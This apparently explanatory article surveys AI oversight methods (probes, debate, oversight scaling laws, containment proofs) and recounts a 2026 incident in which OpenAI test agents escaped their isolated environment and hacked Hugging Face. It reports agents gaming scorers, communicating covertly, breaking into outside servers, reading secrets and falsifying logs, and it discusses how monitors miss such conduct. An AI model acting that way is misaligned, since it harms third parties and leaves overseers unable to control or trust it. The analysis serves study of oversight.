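The highest recent score came from AI agents doing the research themselves. The task was to train a model to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

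That result has not yet carried over to a commercial model. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the score by only half a point, which could be chance. The agents also tried to game the scoring. The researchers could detect and disqualify those entries because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for work beyond human ability.

The method's success also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If the teacher mislabels one example in ten at random, the student may treat the errors as noise and learn the real pattern. But if the teacher always approves a certain kind of bad argument, the student is likely to learn that error too. Bowkis and colleagues say that people's mistakes about AI safety could well be systematic in this way.

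### Reading a model's internal activity

In debate, the judge still relies on what the models write. Interpretability researchers instead study what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which can contain information that never appears in its answer.

A probe is a small program that looks for one pattern in activations, and it takes less compute than any other way of using them. Researchers build a simple probe in three steps.

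1. They collect examples of, say, honest and dishonest answers, and record the model's activations for each.
2. They find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones.
3. They calculate the same sum while the model is working, and raise an alert if it passes a threshold.

For example, if the activations were 2, −1 and 3, and their weights 0.5, 1 and 0.2, the sum would be 0.6. A real probe does the same arithmetic but may use thousands of numbers. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that such a probe can learn from tens to hundreds of examples and takes almost no extra computation to run, because the model has already produced the activations.

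Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that the best probes did about as well as a language model that read the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors were lowest when a probe handled the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8 percent, to a language model, though the size of the improvement was uncertain. Earlier probes did poorly on long inputs, and new designs partly fixed this. People who kept adapting their requests to avoid detection still often succeeded.

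In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on agents, some of which they had given a hidden task alongside their ordinary one. In one set of tests, the best probe had a 98.7 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful step above a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 97.7 percent for the best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions. In a second set, the figures were 98.0 and 97.6 percent.

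Those differences are small, but in another of their tests, no reader could tell the lies from the honest denials by the text alone. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, in conversations with the same structure, and only one was lying. A probe flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

A 3 percent false-alarm rate is too high for a probe to work alone. In the earlier example of a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day, it would produce about 300,000 false alerts daily. The training conversations were also mostly artificial, and the researchers told the agents to pursue the hidden task. An agent that developed such a goal by itself might have different internal activity.

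A lie detector also misses a large class of mistakes. If an agent sincerely believes its faulty proof, it isn't lying when it calls the proof correct. Probes could help expose an agent that deliberately does poor work, but finding the honest errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues requires checking the work itself.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, which translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of a model writes an explanation of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Explanations score higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. To test the method, researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motivation. An auditor discovered the motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time using the explanations, and less than 3 percent of the time using other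 tools.

So the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The explanations can also be wrong, sometimes describing text the model never saw, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. Writing hundreds of tokens about each activation also takes too much compute for routine monitoring, so the method is better suited to examining a model before release.

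### When the overseer falls further behind

Good results between two particular models don't show how well oversight will work when the gap in ability is wider. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with four games between an overseer and an opponent. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11. Each model had one rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent.

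The researchers fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0 percent |
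| Wargames | Prevent a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4 percent |

Debate's estimate is far higher than those for the other games, but a debate judge would be right half the time by picking at random, which almost never works in the other games. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows, with debate levelling off at about 50 percent.

These figures assume that people use intermediate overseers where that helps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. A longer chain makes each check easier but adds places to fail, because every check has to succeed. The next table applies the study's formula to an invented game. In this game, the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides have equal general ability, and each side's skill rises at the same rate as its general ability.

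| Gap in general ability | Success with one overseer | Best number of overseers | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 percent | 2 | 58 percent |
| 800 | 9 percent | 4 | 33 percent |
| 1,200 | 1 percent | 6 | 19 percent |

Intermediate overseers help a lot when the gap in ability is large, but the chance of success still falls as the gap grows. The study found that adding overseers doesn't help at all if the game favours the opponent at equal ability. Developers therefore have a good reason to look for tasks where checking is easier than deceiving.

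The percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the researchers instructed the models to deceive, the games were simple, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from greater general ability than their opponents did. The exception was detecting flaws in code, which is a concern because AI agents now write so much of it.

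### Shared faults, expertise and cost

An AI overseer may have the same faults as the system it checks. If both accept the same false claim, their agreement looks like confirmation. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on claims already known to be true or false. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

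Their formula for how often two overseers accept the same false claim multiplies the overseers' error rates and adds a term for the correlation between their errors. When both error rates are *p* and the correlation is *r*, the result is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose two overseers each accept 25 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, about 6 percent of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 13 percent do. Choosing overseers from different developers might reduce the correlation to 0.26, which lowers the share to 11 percent. Halving each overseer's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 5.5 percent. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that mixing model families made little difference to the number of shared errors, while more accurate overseers shared fewer errors.

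People can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This check is easy to understand, and it caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. But it can't catch errors where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one.

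Human reviewers also add some independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between those of people. This advantage may matter more if models' errors keep growing more alike, a trend measured in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

The objection that few people can check these methods is harder to answer. A person can recalculate a simple probe's output, but can't tell from its thousands of weights whether it detects lying or something that merely accompanied lying in the training examples. AI agents may also invent methods that people struggle to follow, a danger Anthropic calls "alien science".

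Outsiders can still test a method they don't understand by planting known faults, as a company can with its human reviewers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also published their training data so that others could build on it. But tests with planted faults cover only the faults people have thought to plant. Nobody has a complete answer to this objection, and it is a good reason to keep a power switch that doesn't depend on the probe.

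Cost is less of a problem than it used to be. Kramár and colleagues point out that having an equally capable model read everything could double the computing bill, but a probe adds almost nothing and can flag the cases that need a closer look. Debate can also be shorter, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit. Checking work that only experts can judge will probably remain slow, because their time is scarce.

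### Why no program can predict all harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues first circulated in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021, proves that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people. More computing power and better methods would not remove this limit.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would finish, and then did the opposite. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker could be used to solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either.

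1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any harmless program, and write a new one that runs it in isolation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the original program finishes.
4. The harm checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether the original one finishes.
5. Turing proved that no program can reveal this in every case, so there is no perfect harm checker.

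A checker that can't judge every program correctly can still be right about many, and it can reject any it can't verify. Engineers already prove that certain restricted programs are safe, including some that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without such proofs and are confident enough to use their phones, but the researchers doubt that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence.

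The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle somebody could check them all. In practice this is hopeless, since 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

A rule such as "stop after one hour" avoids the problem because it requires no prediction. This doesn't contradict the proof, which defines containment as preventing harmful programs from acting while allowing all others to run. The one-hour rule doesn't meet that definition, because it stops a harmless two-hour calculation halfway through and allows a harmful program to do anything it can within the hour.

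A time limit makes prediction possible in principle, because someone could run an isolated copy of the program for the same number of steps and see whether it performed a forbidden action. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads and how people respond to it, so the copy would need the same inputs. Someone would also have to recognise the harm, which is hard when the flaw is subtle.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests working within the limit by building AI systems only from operations proved safe and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such restrictions would rule out the systems people most want, which need to deal with the whole world, not just a narrow set of inputs.

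### Putting the two together

Sophisticated oversight can give people a reason to stop an agent, but a separate mechanism has to stop it. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs probes while a model produces its answer. Some of the probes can abort the answer immediately, potentially before any harmful text appears. Anyone can check whether the model stopped, even if few people could say exactly what the probe detected. If the probe breaks, a fail-safe default can pause the agent.

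A simple limit can also keep an agent from producing work faster than its overseers can check it. Suppose an agent writes 500 changes to a company's software each day, and the monitors and experts can properly check 200. If the company installs all 500, it will have 3,000 unchecked changes in use after ten days. Capping the agent at 200 changes a day would let the overseers check every one.

When an AI produces a proof, a program or a plan, the most useful simple measure is often a rule that nobody may use the work until it has passed a check. This prevents damage from the mistakes that the check finds, but a mistake that the debaters, the judge and the probes all miss will still get through.

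## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the tests on its own systems, could stop them, and had received several warnings. The incident is therefore a good test of whether simple measures are enough, and OpenAI has published enough dates to check the arguments on both sides.

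### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model the company never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed.

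OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the scoring worked. Many already had an answer that would have passed, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They wrongly believed that OpenAI also checked how they had obtained their answers. Agents often recognised that the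 attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though some refused.

### Six weeks of warnings

The table shows what people knew at each point and what they did about it.

| Date | What people knew | What they did | Time from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop | About six weeks before |
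| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the board and reaching other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | 6 days before |
| July 7 | OpenAI had repaired the known flaw and rebuilt the service | Tests resumed | 4 days before |
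| July 13 | Hugging Face had detected an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access | 2 days after |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests | 8 days after |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | It told Hugging Face and blocked the tests from running | 9 days after |

The agents caused the July 5 alert by accident. They had used the shared service so heavily that it crashed the night before. Rebuilding the service erased their messages as a side effect. By July 8 they had internet access again and a new message board.

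Hugging Face was the first to find the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a language model that separates real signals from noise in security data, and says that connecting those signals revealed the break-in. The company then revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to law enforcement, though it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

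OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI got in touch "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether its own data was safe. It discovered its agents' role three days later. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) highlights OpenAI's request that Hugging Face revoke some exposed credentials, which OpenAI then learned had already been revoked.

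All three dated alerts at OpenAI fell on a weekend, and the break-in began on a Saturday. This may be a coincidence, but agents can operate on any day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, including on weekends.

### Whether people could simply have stopped it

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the timeline as the most interesting part of OpenAI's account. On this reading, people had easy ways to stop the agents but either didn't use them or undid them.

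The events of June 27 are the best evidence for this. Responders had noticed the trouble and traced it to a particular test. They had access to the machines, and pausing an internal test would not have cut off any customers. The only condition for simple measures that was missing was an order to pause the test. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the advice to continue. The activity may have looked normal because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Alert fatigue may also have contributed. Whether the decision was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how many similar alerts the staff were getting and how many turned out to be harmless.

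Cutoffs also worked when people used them. After Hugging Face revoked its credentials, some agents concluded that the service was down for maintenance and waited. An even cruder cutoff seems to have happened by accident early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The attack lost much of its force a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those runs, but they don't know what it was, and nobody has shown that a person meant to stop the attack.

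A faster order to pause the tests on July 19 could have kept agents from reading many of OpenAI's secrets. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for that security tool. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come about two hours before that. However, the responders first had to work out which activity to pause, since the alert concerned the use of credentials and they linked it to ExploitGym only later.

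The events of July 5 are much harder for a defender of simple measures to explain. OpenAI used a simple measure that day by stopping the tests, yet agents were back on the internet soon after the tests resumed. The stop itself worked, but people restarted the tests after repairing the flaw they knew about, and the agents found others. If OpenAI had stopped the test on June 27 and restarted it after a similar repair, much the same thing might have happened a week earlier.

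So a pause would have needed a strict condition for restarting. OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until someone explained everything the agents had been doing, or until the agents no longer had access to the shared service. The second condition would not have required understanding the agents. Cutting off access would have been inconvenient, because agents used the service to install software, but OpenAI did remove the service from the research environment after the break-in.

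### Whether anyone understood the warnings

The other reading is that people failed to stop the agents because they didn't understand the alerts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or its significance.

But the responders on June 27 had known about the board, and so had a team in late May. At least part of the problem was that one group of employees didn't tell another, or didn't make clear why it mattered. That calls for a shared incident log and a rule about whom to inform, rather than a more advanced way of working out what an AI is thinking. OpenAI's technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter account, published the same day, says they "should have".

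The research model was being trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI later used its latest monitoring methods to search the reasoning and actions from millions of runs. It found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Erasing the board therefore removed the messages but not the model's tendency to build another one. These findings are the best evidence in the episode for sophisticated oversight, because no network alarm would have revealed them.

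Even the crude signals were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. Some tasks in OpenAI's research environment were allowed to use the internet and others weren't, so nobody could tell whether an outside connection was a warning sign without knowing which task the agent was doing.

Agents escaped from the isolated environment through previously unknown flaws, even though OpenAI had tested it. This is strong evidence against trusting isolation to hold, but weaker evidence against simple measures, because this isolation was complex. It depended on a large piece of software that many agents shared and that was connected to the internet, and no single person could have checked it completely. A test machine with no network connection would have been simple, but agents could have done fewer of the tasks OpenAI wanted to study. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*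 (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The incident gives less support to the idea that a capable system will deliberately attack people's means of stopping it. The agents' stated aim was to get a passing score, and they did not need to deceive the on-call staff, who had found the message board and let the test continue. Some agents did tamper with records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated, apparently aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. OpenAI says the tampering attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. People missed six weeks of warnings from agents that made little effort to hide, so they would probably do worse against agents that tried to.

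### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan combines simple measures with sophisticated oversight. The table sorts the main changes as they stood at the end of August 2026.

| Change | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared service from the research environment and restrict outside connections to approved destinations | Simple | Service removed; restrictions under way |
| Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Simple | In use |
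| Stop a test automatically if the people on call don't answer | Simple | In development |
| Halt every test of a particular type at once | Simple | In development |
| Decide in advance who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it | Simple | Under way |
| Have AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions in training and tests that involve tools | Sophisticated | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
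| Use AI agents to keep attacking OpenAI's own test environments and find weaknesses | Sophisticated | Expanding |
| Use graders that judge how an agent completed a task, and reward it for stopping when the task is impossible | Sophisticated | Expanding |

The automatic stop is a fail-safe default because the test would end if the staff didn't respond. The stop would have helped on June 27 if nobody had responded, but somebody did, investigated and decided that the test could continue.

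The 30-minute rule is closer to what was needed on June 27, because it makes pausing the default and requires a reason to continue. Its weakness is that a responder who thinks agents in a hacking test are just doing their job could call the alert a "false positive" well within half an hour. The rule would work better if responders had to explain the specific activity they saw, and if an alert about an agent using a network without permission could never count as a false positive.

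OpenAI had run reasoning monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is somewhat generous because OpenAI tried the monitor on an incident it had already studied and had expanded its monitoring since then.

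Other safeguards that were switched off might have prevented much of the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary customer's agent would do this, but better evidence about research inside AI companies, where people sometimes have good reasons to turn safeguards off.

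OpenAI also had trouble confirming that it had stopped everything. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models. Six days later, OpenAI found and shut down another version that had been receiving little traffic. That version was running on the company's own computers, during an emergency that had the attention of its executives.

OpenAI paused a type of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company described the cost and delay as significant. Pausing one test on June 27 would have caused far less expense and delay, although nobody could have been sure then that it would prevent anything.

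### How much outsiders could check

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them to its offices, where they spent six days. They took no payment apart from free use of its models for the investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw".

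The investigators describe many of the limits of their investigation. OpenAI restricted them to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the sighting in late May and the response on July 19. They couldn't question the research model. They had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators found errors in the model's work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no specific case of it lying. Finding out what had happened took sophisticated oversight, which people could only partly check.

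OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that this control meant nobody should call it independent. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also admitted that the possibility of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

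The investigators studied the agents but not the people in charge of them, which is the most serious gap for the dispute over simple measures. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned changes. They can explain in detail why hundreds of agents joined the attack, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue two weeks earlier.

The incident changed the debate. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the company admitted its role. Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning people get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log every case in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and to let outsiders investigate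 the worst ones. Those investigations would look mainly at the agents' motives. An inquiry into this incident would also need to interview the people who received the June 27 alert.
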